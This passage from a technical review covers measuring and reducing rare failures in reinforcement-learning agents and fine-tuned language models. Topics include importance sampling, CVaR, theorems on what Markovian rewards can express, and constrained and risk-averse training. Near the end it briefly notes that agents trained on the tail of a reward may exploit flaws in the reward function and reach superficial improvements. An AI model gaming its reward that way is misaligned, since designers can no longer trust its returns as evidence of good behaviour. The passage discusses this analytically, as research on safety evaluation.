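The estimated failure rate is the average of C × W over all episodes, where C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and W is the natural probability of the starting conditions divided by the probability with which the tester chose them. Suppose 2% of tracks have a sharp bend, and the car crashes on 10% of those and never elsewhere. The true crash rate is 0.2%. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them on tracks with sharp bends, and sees about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is 50 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.2%. With 1,000 random episodes, the tester would have expected only two crashes and might have seen none.

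The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected, but it can still be unreliable. Suppose the car also crashes on 0.2% of ordinary tracks, so the true rate is 0.396%. The 500 tests on ordinary tracks will contain one crash on average, and that crash has a weight of 1.96, as much as 49 crashes on sharp bends. About 37% of the time, they will contain no crashes, and the estimate will be around 0.2%, about half the true rate.

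Uesato and colleagues cut the number of episodes needed to find a single failure about 200-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. They cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by much less, about 15-fold and 34-fold, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure. They show that the best way to spread the tests is to weight each situation's usual frequency by the square root of its failure probability, so a situation 100 times as likely to produce a failure as another should be oversampled only ten times as much.

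The predictor must correctly identify which situations are more dangerous, but its estimates of how often the agent fails can be wrong. Because it learns from weaker agents, it tends to overestimate failure rates, but overestimating them all by the same factor doesn't change which tests are chosen. The method can miss failures if the finished agent fails in ways the weaker agents didn't. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result whenever they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

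The method also doesn't help when failures are unrelated to the starting conditions. If agent A's crashes are equally likely from any start, there are no riskier starts to look for.

Uesato and colleagues ran an experiment close to a reward designer's problem, comparing 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After about 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Tests chosen with the predictor quickly exposed the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable as the one from random testing. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability went up and down during training. However, all 50 versions had trained on the same reward. A designer comparing different reward functions would probably need a predictor for each, because agents trained on different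 rewards may fail in different places.

The same weights work for CVaR. In the threshold formula, the tester multiplies each episode's shortfall below b by that episode's weight before averaging.

### Later methods for trained agents

He and colleagues apply a similar idea to more recent robots. Their simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 episodes before retraining. They train a risk model on new episodes from the current agent instead of relying on old agents, and they use it mainly to choose further training data. For the four-legged robot and for a physical arm that picks up a banana, they also sample some test conditions more often than others and correct for this with importance weights.

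The physical tests show that a small number of trials provides little information, even with this help. He and colleagues estimated that retraining and switching between two policies cut the arm's failure rate from 11.15% to 3.72%, but they call the estimates imprecise. They ran 50 trials, with weights so uneven that, by a standard measure, the trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

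Most of the other recent work concerns language models. Safety training can make a bad response so rare that nobody can measure its rate directly. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the change that safety training made to a model's word probabilities to make failures common again. They measure the failure rate in this altered model and extrapolate back to the original. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses and a scan that needs no labels and little compute, they estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of responses. The altered model has the same role as Uesato and colleagues' half-trained agents.

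*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from an altered model. It warns that, as with the ordinary tracks, the kinds of failure the altered model seldom produces get very large weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limit the weights by drawing some tests from the natural distribution. If one test in ten comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed ten.

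*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds the dangerous region by sampling, shifting the sampling towards the failures it finds, and sampling again. Uesato and colleagues rejected that approach for the humanoid because the agent falls only once in 110,000 episodes, which leaves the search with no failures to move towards. The approach should suit failures that are common enough to appear in the first few batches.

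*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses a graded score for how close the model comes to failing on each task, and fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its highest scores are accurate. A reward designer could borrow the graded score without the fine-tuning, for example by recording a car's smallest distance from other vehicles. Near misses are more common than crashes, but they are useful only if they have the same causes.

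### What each budget can buy

With 10 to 50 episodes per agent, a designer should look at the returns and recordings of the worst few but make no claims about failure rates. One recorded crash can be enough to show that the penalty is too small. But agent A has a 13% chance of completing 50 episodes without a crash, so a set of recordings with no crashes is weak evidence of safety.

A failure count becomes useful at about 100 episodes if the designer gives an interval with it. Four crashes in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish agent A from an agent that crashes in a third of its episodes, but not from one that crashes in 2%.

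Estimating the 5th percentile takes several hundred episodes. With 100 episodes, its 95% interval runs from the worst return to the tenth worst. With 1,000, it runs from about the 37th worst to the 64th worst, which is usually a narrow range when returns vary smoothly. Unlike the limit for CVaR, this interval requires no assumption about the lowest possible return. The interval doesn't help with agent A, because the 37th worst return is a crash and the 64th worst is a success.

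CVaR is a rough guide at 1,000 episodes and a fairly good estimate at 10,000. Guaranteeing its accuracy, assuming only that returns have a lower limit, takes tens of thousands of episodes. Whatever the number of episodes, reports should give the failure count alongside CVaR, because the count is more precise and shows how many bad episodes are in the CVaR average.

Parallel simulation often makes these episode counts feasible. If each of the 2,048 simulator copies in Lee and colleagues' setup ran one test episode with agent A, the designer would see about 82 crashes. The designer could then estimate the crash rate to within about one percentage point and CVaR, usually, to within 35 points of its true value. Eureka already has results from its parallel copies, and sorting them before averaging would take almost no extra computation.

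The episodes that training already produces can misrepresent how often the finished agent fails. During training the agent is still changing and may be exploring at random, so some of its failures would not happen afterward. Short episodes can also be overrepresented. If the designer collects whatever has finished after a fixed time, the sample will include early crashes while many long, successful episodes are still running. Running one complete episode per copy with the finished agent avoids both problems, but it adds noticeably to the total computation when training is short. For an agent trained for a million steps, 1,000 test episodes of 500 steps add 500,000 simulation steps, though without any learning updates. This is another reason to save the large tests for the finalists.

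On a physical robot or a real road, the designer may never run more than a hundred episodes. Fifty trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 6%. Uesato and colleagues designed their method with this situation in mind. Its predictor can screen thousands of starting conditions on a computer before anyone runs the machine, but they tested the method only in simulation. A designer with 50 physical trials would do best to spend some on the conditions that looked most dangerous in simulation, choose the rest at random, and study the recordings of any failures.

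## What a designer can change after seeing a bad tail

A designer who has found bad episodes can change the reward function, the information the agent receives, or the training objective. The easiest change is a larger penalty, which is sometimes enough.

### Raising the penalty

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. The safe way always returns 85, like agent B. The risky way returns 100 in 96% of episodes and −L in the other 4%, when the agent crashes. The mean return of the risky way is

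0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × L = 96 − 0.04L.

With L = 100, the risky way is agent A. Its mean of 92 is higher than the safe way's 85, so an agent trained to maximise the mean will choose the risky way. The two means are equal at L = 275. If the designer sets L to 300, the risky way's mean falls to 84, and a well-trained agent switches to the safe way. The crash rate drops from 4% to zero, and the 5% CVaR under the original reward rises from −60 to 85. But the mean under the original reward falls from 92 to 85, so a designer who saw only the mean might reverse the change.

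The penalty needed depends on the crash rate. If the risky way crashes in a share p of episodes, the two ways break even at

L = 15/p − 100.

A designer who has seen four crashes in 100 test episodes knows only that the crash rate is probably between 1% and 10%, so the break-even penalty could be anywhere from 50 to 1,400. The designer can avoid this uncertainty by running Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation backwards, starting from an acceptable crash rate instead of the measured one. A designer who would accept at most one crash in 1,000 episodes in exchange for 15 extra points needs a penalty of 14,900.

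A penalty that large also affects every other decision that carries a risk of crashing. Suppose the agent must choose elsewhere in the task between continuing with a 1% risk of crashing and stopping with a return of 0. With L = 300, continuing has a mean return of 96. With L = 14,900, the mean is −50, so the agent stops. That may be right for a car among pedestrians, but it is too cautious for a warehouse robot that would only dent a shelf.

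The agent also has to experience a crash before the penalty can influence it. If the risky way crashes once in 1,000 episodes, an agent that tries it 500 times has a 61% chance of never crashing. Until the first crash, the risky way appears to return 100, however large the penalty.

The designer can give the agent an earlier signal by penalising situations that lead to crashes, such as driving too close to the car in front. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, suggest that an agent told to avoid risky states may cope better with an imperfect simulator than one told only to avoid unsafe states. A risky state is one from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. But which states are risky depends on how the environment works. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function can express this kind of instruction in any single environment, but that, trivial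 cases aside, no one reward function expresses it in all of them. For example, a following distance that is safe on a dry road is too short on ice, so the designer would have to revise the penalty for each road condition.

### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

A reward function can detect a crash, but some bad episodes contain no such event. A delivery robot might lose a minute at each of 60 junctions and arrive an hour late, although no single delay was serious. In such cases, a designer may want the agent to be cautious about the total.

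Economists describe this kind of caution with a utility function, such as the square root, in which each extra point adds less utility than the one before. With the square root, a sure return of 85 has a utility of about 9.2, while an even chance of 200 or nothing has an expected utility of about 7.1, although its mean return is 100. A designer might therefore try to write a new reward function whose return equals the square root of the old return.

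Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. Their theorem covers scalar, Markovian rewards, which means that the reward for each step is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose two such reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order by return. Then

return under the first = a + b × return under the second,

where a and b are constants and b is positive. The new reward function can shift or stretch the old returns but cannot bend them. The standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic) are all curved, so no reward of this kind can reproduce them. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, meaning that a reward one step later counts for at least half as much. In practice the factor is typically 0.9 or higher.

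A task with two identical steps and no discounting shows where the restriction comes from. Because the steps are identical, each gives the same reward s for success and f for failure. The possible returns are 2f, s + f and 2s, and the middle one is always halfway between the others. A risk-averse designer wants the first success to add more than the second, but no choice of s and f can achieve this.

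The restriction also affects what the agent does. Suppose the first stage of a task gives a reward of either 144 or 0, with equal probability. In the second stage, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 9 and an equal chance of 25 or 0. The designer's utility is the square root of the total reward.

| Won in the first stage | Expected utility of the sure 9 | Expected utility of the gamble |
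|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 144 | 12.37 | 12.50 |

The designer wants the agent to take the sure 9 if it has won nothing and to gamble if it has already won 144. But the agent is in the same second-stage state either way, and its remaining rewards depend only on that state and its action. Under any given reward function, the same choice is therefore best in both cases. Skalse and Abate give the same intuition for their theorem, that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected.

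Raising the crash penalty L from 100 to 300 bends the returns, because it lowers the crash's return and leaves the returns of 85 and 100 unchanged. This works despite the theorem because each episode in that example has one choice and one outcome, so the final state records everything that happened. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, a designer can bend the returns in any way. They consider this exception unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Their objection is weaker for a designer who works with a single known simulator, as Eureka does on each of its tasks.

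The exception also applies to text generation. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so each state has only one possible history. A developer could replace a response's score with a curved function of that score, giving more weight to differences among the worst responses, and the reward would still depend only on the current state and action.

In a weaker sense, reward functions can express almost any behaviour. If the designer already knows exactly what the agent should do in every state, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate set this sense aside because training on a complex task seldom finds the best possible agent, so the reward function also has to rank imperfect agents correctly.

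### Giving the agent a running total

If the right choice depends on earlier rewards, the designer can include their running total in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* and call the total the agent's stock. They take the idea from Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 to maximise CVaR.

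With the running total in the state, the designer can turn a utility function f into a reward. When there is no discounting, the reward for each step is the change in utility:

new reward = f(total after the step) − f(total before the step).

Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting total. The starting utility is fixed, so maximising expected return also maximises expected utility. In the two-stage task, winning 144 earns a reward of 12. From there, the gamble adds 1 or nothing, averaging 0.5, while the sure 9 adds only 0.37. After winning nothing, the gamble adds 5 or nothing, averaging 2.5, while the sure 9 adds 3. Ordinary training can now produce both choices the designer wanted.

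Ávila Pires and colleagues set out when this works. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and there is no discounting, any utility function will do, as long as the expected size of the new reward is bounded. With discounting, the running total has to be rescaled at every step, and the utility function must satisfy

f(γc) = κ × f(c) + (1 − κ) × f(0)

for every total c. Here γ is the original discount factor, and κ is the discount factor for the new reward. If episodes can continue indefinitely, there must also be a limit on how steeply f can rise. The square root meets the first condition but not the second, because it becomes infinitely steep near zero. The exponential utility fails the first as soon as there is any discounting.

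Even with a running total, a reward can express only goals that amount to maximising an expected utility. A designer might regard any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable, whether it is one in ten or one in a million. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that no reward function can express this preference, because it is not an expected utility. They describe another method that designers can use to pursue it in tasks of limited length without discounting. The method tracks the whole distribution of returns for each action rather than only the mean.

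### Finding the threshold for CVaR

CVaR is not an expected utility either, but the designer can work around this by fixing the threshold b in its threshold formula. The only part of the formula the agent can then influence is the average shortfall below b, and minimising that is an expected-utility goal.

The designer starts the running total at −b, so that it tracks where the agent is relative to the threshold. The utility is the total when it is negative and zero otherwise, so the agent earns reward for reducing its shortfall and nothing for going beyond b. This utility function meets all the conditions above, with or without discounting. After training, the designer evaluates the CVaR formula for this b, repeats the process for other values of b, and keeps the agent and threshold with the highest result. Because the agent sees the running total, the designer can train one agent for many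 thresholds.

The choice between the safe and risky ways shows that the search over b is essential. The table gives the formula's result for a 5% tail, with the crash return set back to −100.

| Threshold b | Safe way | Risky way |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | −64 |
| 85 | 85 | −63 |
| 90 | −10 | −62 |
| 95 | −105 | −61 |
| 100 | −200 | −60 |

The highest value in the table is 85, for the safe way at b = 85. But an agent trained with b = 100 will take the risky way, because every safe episode falls 15 points short of that threshold, while only 4% of risky episodes fall short. Agent A's 5th percentile is 100, so a designer who took the threshold from the old agent's returns and kept it fixed would train a new agent that also takes the risky way.

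An algorithm that adjusts the threshold and the agent together could get stuck in the same place. If agent A starts taking the safe way in 1% of episodes, its CVaR falls from −60 to −61.4, because returns of 85 replace some of the 100s in the tail. Always taking the safe way would raise the CVaR to 85, but small steps in that direction lower it. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned fine-tuning learns the threshold alongside the language model. They prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, but this doesn't guarantee that it finds the best possible model.

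There is some evidence that running totals can work with large neural networks. Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent that receives the total as an extra input, and report that this single agent, once trained, could reach various requested scores in the video game Pong. In Eureka, an automated design loop, the language model writes only the reward function, so someone would also have to add the running total to the agent's observations. GIFT is closer to what the method needs because its language model also designs some of the agent's inputs.

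### Limiting the cost

The designer can also keep the reward function and change how training uses it. Safe reinforcement learning often maximises the return subject to a limit on the average cost. A common type of algorithm subtracts λ × cost from the return, raising the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below.

Suppose each crash counts as 1 toward the constraint, the crash return stays at −100, and the designer allows crashes in 1% of episodes. An agent that always takes the risky way crashes in 4% of episodes, so λ rises. The risky way's 7-point advantage in mean return disappears when 0.04λ = 7, at λ = 175. Adding the 100 points that a crash already loses gives 275, the same break-even penalty as before. The designer only had to specify an acceptable crash rate for the algorithm to find this penalty.

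The best agent under this limit takes the risky way in a quarter of its episodes, crashes in 1% of all episodes, and has a mean return of 86.75. No fixed penalty would single out this agent. The best agent always takes the risky way if the penalty is below 275 and never does if it is above 275, while at exactly 275 every mixture of the two is equally good. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single reward function can express the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every agent meets.

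As with E2CFD, a limit on the average cost can still permit rare disasters. WCSAC, an algorithm that Yang and colleagues published in 2021, instead limits the cost's CVaR, which is the average over the worst episodes. Suppose a crash has a cost of 200, every other episode has a cost of zero, and the limit is 10. Applied to the average over all episodes, that limit allows crashes in up to 5% of episodes, compared with 0.25% when it is applied to the average over the worst 5%.

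In that example, the designer could have achieved the same thing by lowering the limit on the average from 10 to 0.5. If all failures cost the same, nothing else costs anything, and failures occur in fewer than 5% of episodes, the tail average is 20 times the overall average. The two kinds of limit have different effects only when costs vary. An agent with a cost of 9 in every episode, perhaps from ordinary wear, meets a tail limit of 10 but breaks an average limit of 0.5. A tail limit is therefore useful to a designer who can tolerate small, routine costs but not large, rare ones.

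The same problem arises with language models. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF trains separate models to score a response's helpfulness and harmfulness, then maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit does little to control rare but severe harm. It adds that Safe RLHF often produces models that are again too cautious, being harmless but unhelpful.

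Their alternative is a nested risk measure, which is applied at every token. It starts with a pessimistic value for the last step, uses that to calculate a pessimistic value for the step before, and continues back to the start. This can be much more cautious than taking the tail of the total. Suppose an episode has two stages, each with an independent 5% chance of losing 100 points. The 5% CVaR of the total is −105, because both losses happen together in only 0.25% of episodes. The nested version is −200, because it uses the worst 5% at both stages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nested measures are more conservative, but chose one because it fits the step-by-step calculations of reinforcement learning. They report that their method suppressed rare unsafe responses while keeping the model helpful.

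### Training language models on their worst responses

Training can also target the tail of the reward, without a separate cost function. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model with a reward model, a network that scores the language model's responses. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes this procedure so that training concentrates on the lowest-scoring responses.

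In each round, the language model writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm trains on the whole batch at first, then leaves out more of the best responses each round until only a chosen fraction remains, such as the worst 40%. The change is gradual because a model trained only on its failures early on would have few successes to learn from. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model they have already fine-tuned on good examples. The reward model stays the same throughout.

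In one task, the language model GPT-2 had to continue the opening of a film review as positively as possible. The table shows the results for the most negative of 5,000 test openings. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 | Sentiment score on the most negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.61 | 44.0 |
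| Fine-tuned on positive examples | −2.47 | 39.6 |
| Then trained on the mean reward | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| Then trained on the worst responses | −0.44 | 47.4 |

Training on the worst responses raised the score by 0.72 compared with training on the mean. With only three seeds per method and standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, part of that gain could be due to chance. The gains on two tasks about avoiding toxic text were smaller (0.36 and 0.27) but large compared with the variation between seeds. A single run with a larger model, GPT-J, gave a similar result on the film reviews.

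Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse model did better than the ordinary one over all prompts, not only the hardest, though perplexity rose by about 7%. When they narrowed the training from the worst 40% of responses to the worst 20%, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

However, these results concern hard prompts rather than rare failures. Chaudhary and colleagues selected the test prompts by how negative the openings were, then averaged over the model's responses to them. Such an average would barely reveal a model that usually answers well but occasionally writes something terrible.

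Liu and colleagues measure the tail within each prompt, which does capture unlucky responses. They trained small models of 70 million parameters with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, using different tail sizes. The table compares models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better, and the three tasks use different scales.

| Task and part of the responses measured | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
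|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful answers, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harmful answers, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |

Only the film reviews show the expected trade-off, a better tail but a lower score over most of the responses. Even there, the loss of 0.10 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 across five seeds. On the other two tasks, the model trained on the narrower tail did at least as well on both measures. None of these figures is the mean over all responses, so a loss among the best 20% could have gone unnoticed.

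Liu and colleagues' method trains a single model that takes the tail size as an input, so users can change how cautious it is, though someone still has to decide which tail size to use. They trained it at five tail sizes and tested it at sizes in between. On the film reviews it scored 0.67 for the worst 20% and 0.90 for the worst 80%, almost the same as models trained separately for each size. The extra inputs and parameters added about 1% to the model's size and 8% to the training time. Telling an ordinary model in the prompt how cautious to be worked much less well.

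Concentrating on failures can also improve ordinary performance. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, trained language models on problems where a response is either correct or incorrect. GRPO, a common training method, compares several responses to the same question, so the model learns nothing from that question when all of them are wrong. Ren and colleagues instead group several questions into a bundle, add up the scores and give extra weight to the worst bundles. When scores can only be 0 or 1, their tail contains no more information than their mean, and bundling solves this because a bundle's total can take many values. *RiskPO* reports a larger share of problems solved than GRPO, both at the first attempt and within several attempts.

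### Does tail training replace feedback to the designer?

If an algorithm can train an agent on its worst episodes, the designer may not need to see them. The designer could write a reward for ordinary performance, choose a tail size and leave the rest to training. In the choice between the safe and risky ways, an agent that successfully maximised the 5% CVaR would take the safe way even if the crash return stayed at −100, so nobody would have to calculate a penalty. Training can also use thousands of episodes, whereas a designer makes only a few revisions.

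This argument is convincing when the reward function scores bad episodes correctly and the only problem is that the agent takes too much risk. But the algorithm measures the tail with the designer's reward function, so any mistake in that function also affects the algorithm.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's driving reward favors an agent that sometimes crashes just before the destination over one that sometimes stops safely halfway. Training on the tail would strengthen that preference, because the crashing agent's lead is much larger on CVaR than on the mean. The designer has to raise the collision penalty from 10 to more than about 649, above which a crash just short of the destination scores worse than a safe stop. Ordinary training on the mean would then also favor the agent that stops. No choice of tail size would fix the fault, but the designer could find it by looking at one recorded crash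 and its return.

An example from Chaudhary and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem in text. A film review calls the film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". In the continuation from the model trained on the worst responses, the acting was fantastic and the reviewer would watch the film over and over. The reward model gives this continuation a score of 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the one from the model trained on the mean. Training on the worst responses raised the score in one of the worst cases, but the review now contradicts itself. A designer who read it could revise the reward to value consistency as well as positive sentiment. Liu and colleagues also warn that reward models are imperfect proxies for human judgement and that training on them can lead to superficial improvements.

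Tail training also makes the tail of returns less useful as a warning. Before such training, low returns in the worst episodes may alert the designer to a problem. Afterwards, the agent has learned to raise those returns, either by behaving better or by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Tail training therefore gives the designer more reason to check the worst episodes with a separate measure of fitness, and to watch or read some of them.
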